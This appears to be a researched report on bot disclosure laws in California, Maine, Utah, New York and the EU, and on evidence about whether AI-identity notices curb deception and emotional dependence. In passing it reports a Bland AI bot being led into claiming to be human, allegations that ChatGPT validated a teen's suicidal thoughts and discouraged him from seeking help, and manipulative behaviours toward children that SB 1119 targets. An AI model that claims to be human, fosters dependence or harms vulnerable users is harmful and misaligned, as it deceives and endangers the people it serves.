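# Do mandatory bot disclosure laws reduce deception and emotional over-attachment?

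## What disclosure is supposed to achieve

Bot disclosure laws require whoever runs an automated conversation system to tell people they are talking to a machine. California's law has applied since 2019 to bots that pose as humans to make sales or win votes. Since 2025, legislatures have extended the requirement to companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Replika and Character.AI are examples, though people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for company.

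The operator, the company or person that makes the chatbot available, must tell users that they are talking to an AI, not a human. This identity disclosure may appear once, at or before the start of a conversation (an up-front notice), reappear at intervals (a repeated reminder), or stay on the screen throughout (a persistent label).

### Two aims

Lawmakers want disclosure to prevent identity deception, in which a user mistakes a bot for a human. They also want it to limit emotional dependence on chatbots that users already know aren't human.

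The debate over SB 243, California's companion-chatbot bill, distinguished preventing deception from reducing emotional over-attachment. Trade groups led by TechNet objected that the state already had a law against deceptive bots, and that general-purpose models were much less likely to confuse people about what they are. In *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill was "not about tricking users into thinking a chatbot is human" but about the psychological consequences of intense relationships with artificial agents.

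Yet one of the bill's main tools, as it then stood, was a notice reminding the user that the chatbot is not human, shown at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that. An earlier analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), presented these notices as a way to counteract addiction, emotional reliance and damage to real-world relationships. That reasoning needs separate evidence that reminding users a chatbot is not human weakens their emotional attachment to it.

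Attachment to a chatbot is an emotional bond, felt as closeness, comfort or distress at separation. It becomes emotional dependence when it is strong enough to harm the user or displace other relationships. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* warns against presuming that human-like interaction is harmful, and instead identifies problems by impaired control, distress, or reliance that pushes out offline activities the person values. Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence because, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out, similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment or with a central role in managing one's emotions. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, concludes that the available evidence does not establish dependence on a chatbot as a clinical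 disorder. If a label slightly lowers users' ratings of closeness, that alone does not show that it has prevented dependence.

### ELIZA and social responses to computers

For as long as chatbots have existed, people have responded to them emotionally despite knowing they were machines. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly rephrases the patient's statements as questions.

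*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) gives a full account of the program's method, which was text substitution. The program scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence with a template, and fitted one of the pieces into a stock reply. "I am very unhappy these days" could produce a question about how long the user had been very unhappy these days. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, and Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program.

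Weizenbaum opened that paper by saying that once a program's workings are explained plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away", an idea very close to the one behind disclosure laws. A year later, Weizenbaum (1967) told a story in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that suggests otherwise. A secretary who had watched him work on the program for a long time asked to try it. She "knew she was talking to a machine", he wrote, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

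The anecdote is thin evidence, because the secretary may simply not have wanted her employer to read over her shoulder. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role throughout, so some of their involvement followed from his instructions. *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) describes how later writers merged the secretary with the unnamed "young lady" whose conversation Weizenbaum printed, and how the published transcript differs from versions in the MIT archive. It accepts that the secretary did use the program, and quotes Weizenbaum's broader claim, from a 1976 book, that brief exposure to ELIZA "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". That is one observer's impression, but it gave rise to the term "ELIZA effect", the tendency to read understanding into a program's output.

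Identity deception turned up with the same program. Weizenbaum found some users very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues ran experiments on how people respond to computers. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of studies and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers", an idea known as the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists some of the findings: people returned a computer's politeness, applied gendered expectations to computers with gender cues, and favored a computer on their own team, all while denying that computers warranted such treatment. Participants already knew they were dealing with computers, so a disclosure notice would not have corrected any mistake about identity.

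One of the classic results has not held up well. In the original 1994 politeness experiment, a desktop computer presented facts, gave a test and praised its own teaching. Participants rated it more kindly when they gave their ratings on that computer than on an identical one in another room (5.6 versus 4.5 on the study's index), much as people are polite to an interviewer who asks about himself. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to new technology and stop once it is familiar, but participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared data and been polite to both.

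It is unclear how far this carries over to companion chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules. Current chatbots adapt to the user and remember past conversations. Social behavior toward them also changes with use. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research in which politeness toward AI declined during an interaction, faster than it does between humans. The social response is less automatic and less permanent than Nass and colleagues believed. When it fades, the cause is more likely to be familiarity than learning that the machine is a machine, because participants knew that from the start.

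### From notice to effect

A notice has to get through several steps before it can change anything.

1. The operator delivers it. The Assembly committee describes a mock call from a dermatology office in which a customer-service bot from the company Bland AI, despite instructions to disclose that it was an AI, was easily led into claiming to be human. Some laws also waive the notice where the artificial nature of the system is obvious to a reasonable person, an exception that Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, think could cover many companion products.
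2. The user notices it. A line of small print under the text box may fail here.
3. The user understands it. A child might read "artificially generated" without gathering that no person is on the other end.
4. The user believes it, and goes on believing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites press reports of a Belgian man who, over an extended period of use, came to think that his chatbot was a real person. He later died by suicide.
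5. The user learns something new. Anyone who has downloaded an app that advertises AI companions has usually learned the main fact already.
6. The new knowledge changes what the user feels or does.

If nine in ten users got through each of the six steps, only about half (53%) would get through all of them. Laboratory studies mostly test the later steps, because experimenters can put a label directly in front of participants and check that they read it. The results may therefore overstate how well the same label works in a busy app.

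To prevent identity deception, a notice only has to leave the user with the true belief that they are talking to a bot. It fails if the user never receives it, doesn't read it, misunderstands it or doesn't believe it. Whether the user then trusts the bot less, or buys less from it, is a separate question. To limit dependence, the notice must also change how the user feels or behaves. But most companion users would probably learn nothing from the notice, so it would fail before it could affect their feelings.

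Disclosure could get around that obstacle in two ways. First, a notice could give users information beyond the fact that the companion is an AI. Frei and Sparzynski want users to learn that it lacks consciousness, feels nothing and cannot return their empathy, which users may not have grasped even if they know it is an AI. Second, a reminder could work without giving new information, by bringing a known fact back to mind or by interrupting a long session. But if the interruption produces the effect, a message about the time would presumably work as well as a reminder that the companion is an AI.

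At the last step, disclosure can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Frei and Sparzynski say that people who know they are talking to a machine may trust it more and tell it more about themselves, especially if they are socially anxious. People who fear judgment may find it easier to confide in a machine because it cannot judge them.

### The right to know

Some reasons for disclosure do not depend on its measured effects. The main one is that people have a right to know whether they are talking to a person or a bot. They decide what to confide and how much weight to give advice partly based on who or what they are talking to. An operator who lets a user believe that a bot is a person takes that decision away, and wrongs the user even if the conversation goes well and the user never finds out. Similarly, a surgeon owes a patient the facts about an operation even if the patient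 would have agreed without them.

A plain duty to disclose is also easier to enforce. California's older law applies only where someone uses a bot with intent to mislead, and intent is hard to prove. Under a plain duty, a regulator can simply check whether the disclosure was made.

Surveys can establish whether people want to know they are talking to a bot, and experiments can establish how often they mistake bots for humans and whether a notice corrects them. Evidence of harm from disclosure would also matter, because a right to know can conflict with other interests. One such interest is free speech, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that mandatory disclosures implicate free-speech principles. But finding that informed users buy, vote and bond exactly as uninformed users do would not refute the right to know.

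The right supports an up-front notice and a truthful answer whenever the user asks, but it gives little support to reminding people every three hours that they are talking to a bot when they already know. Repeated reminders have to be justified by their effects, or by evidence that users forget.

### Terms for reading the studies

To learn whether a label has an effect, researchers compare people who see it with a control group who do not. Assigning people to the groups at random makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including loneliness and past experience with chatbots. Without random assignment, comparisons easily mislead. For example, if an operator showed reminders only to its heaviest users, those users would look more attached even if the reminders had no effect.

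Effect size measures how large a difference is. A common version, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.5, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

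A single study can only estimate an effect, so researchers report a confidence interval, which is a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. They usually calculate a 95% interval, using a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. More participants make the interval narrower. When it includes zero, researchers report "no significant effect", which means that chance alone could fairly easily have produced a difference of that size, not that they have shown there is no effect.

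Heyselaar's politeness study found an effect size of −0.03 with groups of 74 and 58 people, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.37 to 0.31. The 1994 result, about 1.6 on the same scale, is far outside that range, but the replication cannot exclude a small effect of 0.2. Heyselaar chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, and the chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 was only about 20%.

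An equivalence test allows a stronger conclusion. The researcher chooses in advance the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.5 in either direction, and checks whether the confidence interval (by convention 90% for this test) falls entirely within those limits. Heyselaar's interval, about −0.32 to 0.26, would pass, and one could then conclude that any effect is smaller than medium. With limits of 0.2, the same data would fail the test and leave the question open. A disclosure experiment on a few dozen people that reports only "no significant effect" leaves an even wider range of effects possible, including a sizeable benefit or harm.

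## California's 2019 bot law and other laws requiring a single notice

Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 1001, the first American law aimed at bots, in September 2018, and it took effect on July 1, 2019. Its sponsor, State Senator Robert Hertzberg, and his colleagues were worried about the bots and fake accounts that spread divisive messages around the 2016 presidential election, and about commercial tricks such as selling fake followers in bulk or posting automated reviews. The law bans a particular kind of deception, and labeling a bot is one way to comply. People often describe it more broadly, as a law requiring bots to identify themselves.

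### What SB 1001 prohibits

California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an "automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed this wording because it leaves out simple tools such as vacation responders and scheduled tweets.

It is unclear how much human involvement takes an account outside the law's definition of a bot. ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), an article by the lawyer Richard Schwartz, gives the example of a customer-service account that automates the first few exchanges and then hands over to an employee, which might not count as a bot. Another flaw is that "person" in this law includes corporations, so a company could argue that its bot's posts are the result of a person, the company itself. A court would probably reject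 that argument, since it would exempt every corporate bot. Even so, the draft text in *AB 410* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to widen the law, used "human being" instead.

California's law applies only to bots that communicate with someone in the state through a public-facing website or app. Ordinary phone calls therefore seem to fall outside it, even though legislators were still debating the bill when Google released Duplex, which phones businesses to book appointments and says "um" like a person.

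A prosecutor must then prove two kinds of intent. The person using the bot must intend to mislead people about its artificial identity, and must do so for the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". The second requirement is much more demanding. For example, a clothing shop might give its bot a human name and photograph and have it tell customers, truthfully, that a jacket costs $60. The shop has misled customers about who is talking, but it has not deceived them about the content of the communication.

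The law firm Cooley thinks intent may be easier to prove than it looks. It may be enough to show that a company deliberately used an unlabeled bot that people could reasonably mistake for a human. That evidence would help prove intent to mislead people about the bot's identity, but it would not establish intent to deceive them about the content of the communication unless a court treated the speaker's identity as part of that content. Because the law requires both kinds of intent, it covers only deliberate deception and does not protect someone who mistakes a bot for a human when nobody planned the mistake.

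Finally, the deception must aim to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. On Cooley's broad reading, a customer-service bot that gently suggests an upgrade could meet this condition, and so could political posts that never mention a candidate. Law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they're not human*, wondered where the line was, especially when bots can generate text that nobody predicted.

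A bot can break the law on a website of any size, including a small shop's. The ban applies to bots used "online", a term that the statute defines without a minimum audience. The threshold of 10 million monthly US visitors is part of the definition of a separate term, "online platform", which appears in only one other place, a clause stating that the law imposes no duty on the platforms' service providers. Some early readers mistakenly thought the law applied only on very large platforms. EFF described it as limited to those that met the threshold, and ABTL's article concluded that bots on retail websites were unaffected.

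Even someone who meets all these conditions can avoid liability under SB 1001 by disclosing that the account is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Schwartz expected a label in the account's name or biography to be enough, and the law doesn't require the operator to repeat it. Cooley points out that the operator of a labeled bot can still violate other consumer-protection laws if the bot makes false claims about a product.

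Suppose a diet pill company runs an automated account called Dana. Dana's posts describe a nurse who lost 30 pounds on the pills, and they link to the company's shop.

- Software writes all the posts, so Dana is a bot.
- Californians can read and reply to the posts on a public website.
- The company wants readers to believe that Dana is a real nurse.
- It knows that the story of the lost weight is false.
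- It is trying to sell pills.

The company violated SB 1001. It could have complied by putting "automated account" prominently in Dana's profile, but the testimonial would still have been false advertising.

California's law does not cover @chp_la, an account that Schwartz describes as posting automated alerts about California Highway Patrol activity. Even if its operator hid the automation so that followers would imagine a person typing, the operator would not be selling anything or seeking votes. For the same reason, the law would not cover a companion chatbot that claims to be human to keep a lonely user talking. The law might apply if the chatbot's operator used that lie to sell a subscription.

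### Enforcement since 2019

SB 1001 names no enforcer, sets no penalty and gives individuals no right to sue. *Siri*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, predicted that the state attorney general, and perhaps district and city attorneys, would enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs might also try to use it to obtain an injunction or get their money back.

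A private suit under SB 1001 itself would probably fail. California courts ask whether the Legislature showed an intention to let individuals sue, and ABTL's article found no sign of this in the bill's history. Legislators also seem to have expected little public enforcement. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the Department of Justice's costs in the tens of thousands of dollars, which Schwartz took to mean funding for less than one full-time attorney a year.

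Web searches found no lawsuits or enforcement actions under SB 1001. Such searches could easily miss a settlement or a minor claim within a larger consumer case. But the lack of any prominent case in more than seven years suggests that prosecutors rarely or never use the law.

Prosecutors and plaintiffs might not use SB 1001, partly because an investigator first has to establish that the account is a bot. Jeremy Gillula of EFF said in Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* that governments aren't in a good position to do that. Prosecutors and plaintiffs can also use other laws. According to Schwartz, facts that proved a violation would probably also support a claim for fraud or negligent misrepresentation, as long as the victim had justifiably relied on the lie. He doubted that SB 1001 would amount to more than "a cumulative obligation not to defraud". These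 other laws are harder to use against election bots, because a voter would struggle to prove reliance or put a value on the damage.

The law may still have changed what companies do. The law firm Cooley told businesses that a clear notice was the most straightforward way to avoid liability, and a company that followed this advice would never appear in a court record. By 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was describing disclosure as the industry standard for large language models and customer-service bots. It is hard to know how much of this SB 1001 caused, since companies with nothing to hide might have labeled their bots anyway.

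The people Hertzberg most wanted to stop have the least reason to comply. The committee conceded that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose, but hoped that labels on the bots that did comply would make consumers more vigilant. Labels could also make consumers less vigilant, if those used to seeing them start to assume that any unlabeled account is human.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed the intent requirements and the limit to sales and votes, but it stalled when a committee held it in August 2025, which left the 2018 wording in place. The version before the committee would have required anyone using an autonomous bot that a reasonable person could take for a human to make sure it disclosed its nature in its first communication and answered truthfully when asked. It would also have expressly empowered the attorney general and local prosecutors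 to enforce these duties.

### The free-speech objection

SB 1001 is narrow largely because of concerns about free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and a mandatory label is a message that a bot's operator may not want to send. Hertzberg's original bill covered all bots, whatever their purpose. EFF objected that bots often convey real people's speech through a program, and that the bill would have covered parodies and art projects. One such project, @GreatArtBot, posts images generated by an algorithm and leaves viewers to wonder whether they are art, an ambiguity that a mandatory label could spoil.

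In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) argued that a law covering all bots would be too broad, because the concerns behind it are about particular political and commercial uses. They also worried about anonymous speakers, since someone accused of running an illegal bot might have to reveal their identity to prove they were human. They added that once a system for labeling bots existed, private companies and foreign governments could use it for censorship.

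An early version of SB 1001 gave platforms 72 hours after a user reported an account to decide whether to remove it or label it as a bot. EFF pointed out that platforms would be guessing from clues such as mouse movements and typing speed, and could misclassify disabled people who use dictation software. Trolls could also report their opponents to get them silenced. Hertzberg took the provision out. As a result, the law doesn't require platforms to look for bots, although platforms have the best data for finding them.

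These changes won EFF over. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute suggested that the narrowed law might be a good template for other legislatures. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, concluded that the law would probably survive a constitutional challenge. It found the rule on sales easier to defend than the rule on elections, because deceptive commercial speech has little constitutional protection. But it said transparency alone would probably not be enough in the long term, citing the criticism that disclosure leaves users to understand the information and act on it.

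The argument resumed in 2025 over AB 410, when EFF again objected to labeling harmless chatbots along with deceptive ones. In reply, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguished scripted bots, which deliver messages that somebody wrote, from generative AI, which can produce sentences that none of its programmers chose. The committee drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where she suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as a system's choices become less closely tied to a human's. The committee accepted that someone who carefully shapes a model to express their own views might still be speaking through it. It also stressed that a labeled bot can still talk about anything, and quoted a federal appeals court's statement that judges routinely uphold disclosure requirements.

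Barrett wrote only for herself, in a case about social media moderation, so her opinion settles little about chatbots. But the worry about anonymity is much weaker for commercial chatbots. A company that offers a chatbot under its own name has no anonymity to lose, and nobody has to unmask a private person to establish that the chatbot is software. The objection to compelled speech remains, but "this is an AI" is a short factual statement, and the operator already knows whether it is true.

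### Maine and Utah

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) has no intent requirement. It bars a business from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking the chatbot is human, unless the business gives a clear and conspicuous notice. A breach violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. The clothing shop with the truthful jacket bot would need a notice in Maine, though probably not in California. Maine's law also covers spoken conversation, so it can apply to phone bots.

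Maine's rule requires a notice only if a reasonable consumer might mistake the bot for a human. The same test applies even when the actual user is unusually trusting, very young or confused. The operator of an app sold as an AI companion could therefore argue that the rule never applies to it.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. Only people in licensed or state-certified occupations must give notice up front, and only when they use AI for a high-risk interaction, such as collecting health data or giving legal, medical or mental health advice. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and a business can't defend itself by arguing that the AI made the offending statement.

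Disclosure on request works for customers who already suspect they are talking to a bot, and it spares everyone else a notice they may not need. But the more convincing a bot is, the fewer people will think to ask, so the rule is least useful to the people who are most deceived. The rule also fails if the bot can easily be led to lie, as Bland AI's could.

Utah's law requires businesses to disclose their AI only when somebody asks, but it protects them from enforcement action over disclosure if the AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. A cautious company might well adopt a persistent label to get that protection.

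The two states also define the technology differently. Maine's definition covers any program that simulates human conversation, while Utah's covers only systems that are trained on data and produce unscripted output. ELIZA would therefore fall under Maine's definition but not Utah's.

### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, no later than their first interaction. The rule applies even if the system isn't used to sell something or influence a vote, no one intends to deceive, and the user doesn't ask. The provider is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of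 a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they set out how the Commission thinks authorities should apply the rule. Under the guidelines, a provider does not meet the rule by putting a notice only in the terms and conditions, calling the system an "assistant", or telling visitors that services on a website use AI. When the audience may include children, the provider has to word the notice so that children understand it.

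Article 50(1) has exceptions for certain systems used in law enforcement and for interactions where the AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". For the second exception, the Commission wants providers to identify likely users, including people outside the target audience, and consider how observant an average member of that group would be. The level of awareness expected is lower for children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Providers can't rely on this exception if the general public can use the system and that public includes vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious.

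In practice, the exception for obvious AI is narrow. It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a game that is clearly single-player. It does not cover a helpdesk chatbot, because the Commission reasons that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognize one.

On this reading, Frei and Sparzynski's worry that an exception for obvious cases could cover many companion products seems less serious. The Commission lists AI companions among the systems that Article 50(1) covers, and an app open to the public will usually have some vulnerable users. But the Court of Justice has final authority over the interpretation and could read the exception more broadly.

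The Commission says that one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, and warns that people can stop noticing notices. But it considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" in riskier settings, including AI companions, because users may form emotional attachments or dependencies. Its position on companions is therefore close to that of SB 243 and similar American laws, which require repeated reminders. The Commission presents the reminders as a way to keep users aware that they are dealing with an AI, but in that passage it cites no study showing that this awareness weakens emotional attachment.

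The Commission also expects a system to disclose its nature whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that a person is likely to be confused about it. A user like the Belgian man who gradually came to believe that his chatbot was real would be due another notice at that point, even if he had read one on the first day. Recognizing this confusion is technically difficult, because a user who sincerely believes the companion is real may write much the same things as one who is playing along.

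### Three bots under four laws

The table applies the four laws to three unlabeled bots. The answers are simplified, and a court could disagree with some of them.

| Bot | California | Maine | Utah | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's AI chatbot with a human name and photo gives truthful answers about products. No customer asks whether it is human. | Probably no violation, because the answers are true | Notice required | No notice required | Notice required |
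| A free companion app advertises itself as AI, but one user has come to believe that a person writes the replies. The user never asks. | No violation | Probably no notice required, because a reasonable consumer would know | No notice required | Notice required, probably with reminders |
| An AI-run social media account poses as a local voter, replies to people and spreads a story about a candidate that its operator knows is false. | Violation | Outside the law, because it isn't commerce | Outside the law, for the same reason | Notice required |

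Of these four regimes, only California's mentions elections. The European rule is the only one that clearly helps companion users who are confused about whether they are talking to an AI. Only the European Commission's advice on reminders is relevant to users who are attached to a companion they know is an AI.

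## Companion-chatbot laws and their repeated reminders

In 2025 New York and California each passed a companion-chatbot law that requires a notice every three hours. New York requires the notice for all users, while California requires it only for users the operator knows are minors and adds a reminder to take a break. In 2026 both states also restricted how chatbots may behave with children, and ten other states passed companion-chatbot laws.

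### New York's Article 47

Article 47 of New York's General Business Law took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires an operator to notify the user at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. According to the official text in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the notice only has to say that the user "is not communicating with a human". The operator can deliver it in writing or aloud.

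Unlike Maine's law, Article 47 requires a notice even when the chatbot would not fool a reasonable consumer, so most people who receive the notice will probably already know what it tells them.

The New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), a bill from March 2025, would have required a less obvious disclosure, that the companion was "UNABLE TO FEEL HUMAN EMOTION". The notice, in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, would also have stated that the companion was a computer program. The statement about emotion is close to what Frei and Sparzynski want users to learn, but the enacted law does not require one.

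The three-hour interval matters only to people whose conversations last three hours or more. Someone who chats for half an hour every evening sees one notice a day, while someone who chats from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. sees one at 8 and another at 11.

Article 47 doesn't define when an interaction ends, so it is less clear how many notices a person should get if they exchange a few messages every half hour from breakfast to bedtime. The operator must give about five notices if the whole day counts as one 15-hour interaction, but only one if it counts as 30 short interactions. An operator would prefer the second reading, although a person who checks in all day may be more dependent on the companion than someone who has one long conversation.

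New York seems to have wanted the notice to limit use as well as to inform users. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, a copy of the governor's announcement, lists regular notification under the heading "Interrupt extended use". But Article 47 doesn't require the conversation to pause, so an operator could presumably comply by showing a line of text that the user scrolls past.

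The law covers fewer products than its name might suggest. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing three things:

- remembering earlier interactions and preferences, to personalize the conversation and keep it going
- asking emotion-based questions that the user did not prompt
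- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about personal matters

A system has to do all three to fall under Article 47. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and discusses it every night, but never brings up feelings unprompted, might therefore not be covered. The definition also excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could rely on that exclusion even if some customers use the product mainly for companionship.

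The New York State Senate's *Enforcement* lets only the attorney general enforce the notice rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The March 2025 bill would instead have let people sue over violations that led to certain harms, including physical injury from self-harm.

### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has one notice rule for users in general and another for minors.

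The general rule requires a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. The rule sets no interval for repeating the notice. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

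The earlier draft that legislative committees analyzed in 2025 would have required the recurring notice for all users. Under the final law, an adult in California who knows that a companion is software may never see a notice, no matter how many hours they spend with it. The change removed the reminder for adults who are attached to a chatbot but not deceived by it.

The reminder for minors combines advice to take a break with a statement about the chatbot's identity, so if teenagers log off after seeing it, it will be hard to tell which part worked. New York's notice contains only the statement about identity, but comparing the two states wouldn't separate the effects cleanly because their laws cover different users and products.

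California's SB 243 covers more products than New York's Article 47. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition, unlike New York's, does not depend on whether the chatbot keeps a user's history or starts emotional conversations unprompted. Legislative staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and some voice-activated speakers.

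Operators owe the extra duties only to users they know are minors, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that what an operator "knows" may depend on the data it collects. An operator that never asks about age could therefore avoid the reminder, at least until 2027, when a separate California system will start passing age information from devices to apps.

SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. It could be hard to show that a missing reminder caused an injury. A family whose child became dependent on a chatbot would have to argue that a reminder every three hours would have made a difference.

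The law will produce little evidence on that point. Starting in July 2027, operators must report annually how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report how many reminders they showed, whether users stopped chatting afterwards, or how long sessions lasted.

### Twelve states by September 2026

In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted 12 states with companion-chatbot laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington will take effect in 2027.

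All 12 laws require some form of identity disclosure and a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Some require only an up-front notice, while others require repeated or persistent ones. Most of the laws apply to chatbots that have human-like features and sustain relationships, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

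Washington also requires operators to prevent a chatbot from expressly presenting itself as human, since doing so would contradict the notice and make it much less useful. This rule protects all users in Washington, but only minors in several other states.

Most of the laws apply their extra protections for minors when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Colorado goes further and requires operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Its attorney general published proposed rules in August 2026. Georgia imposes a similar duty, but only where it is proportionate to the risk that a user will reach sexually explicit features.

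By September, New York and Rhode Island were the only states whose companion laws lacked extra protections for minors. The other states with such laws generally expect operators to take reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation, and features that maximize engagement, such as points and rewards. Connecticut's law is stricter and forbids operators to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

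There is still no federal equivalent. The GUARD Act, introduced in Congress in October 2025, combined disclosure with a ban on AI companions for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. As introduced, it would have required chatbots to repeat the disclosure every 30 minutes. A year later, Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services that included a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

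Proposals and laws written within about a year of each other set reminder intervals of 30 minutes, two hours and three hours. Their drafters do not seem to have worked from the same evidence about how often people need reminding.

### California's SB 1119

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. According to the Assembly committee's summary of the allegations, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from asking his family for help. Nothing in the summary indicates that he mistook ChatGPT for a person.

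The new law, SB 1119, deletes SB 243's provisions for minors but keeps its general notice. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that allow users under 18 must tell them that they are interacting with AI, starting on July 1, 2027. Operators must reinforce the notice "periodically during extended interactions", in language and a format appropriate to a child.

SB 1119 doesn't set an interval for reminders, but by default it limits a child to one hour of companion use at a time and two hours a day. Under those limits, a reminder due after three hours of continuous use would never appear. Operators will have to show it within the first hour for a child to see it during a session.

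Only a parent can change these defaults, so the limits stay in place if a child's account has no linked parent account. They apply separately to each operator, so a teenager could spend two hours with one company's chatbots and then move to another's.

A two-hour limit restricts use directly, so it works even if the child ignores every notice and feels no differently about the companion. But it could also cut off a child who is getting harmless comfort, and it doesn't make the conversations within those two hours any less intense.

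For that, SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing the following with a child:

- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
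- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them
- praising or flattering the child excessively

The default settings also switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. Without that memory, a chatbot can't bring up the argument a user had with a friend last week, so it is less able to pass for a person who has been thinking about it.

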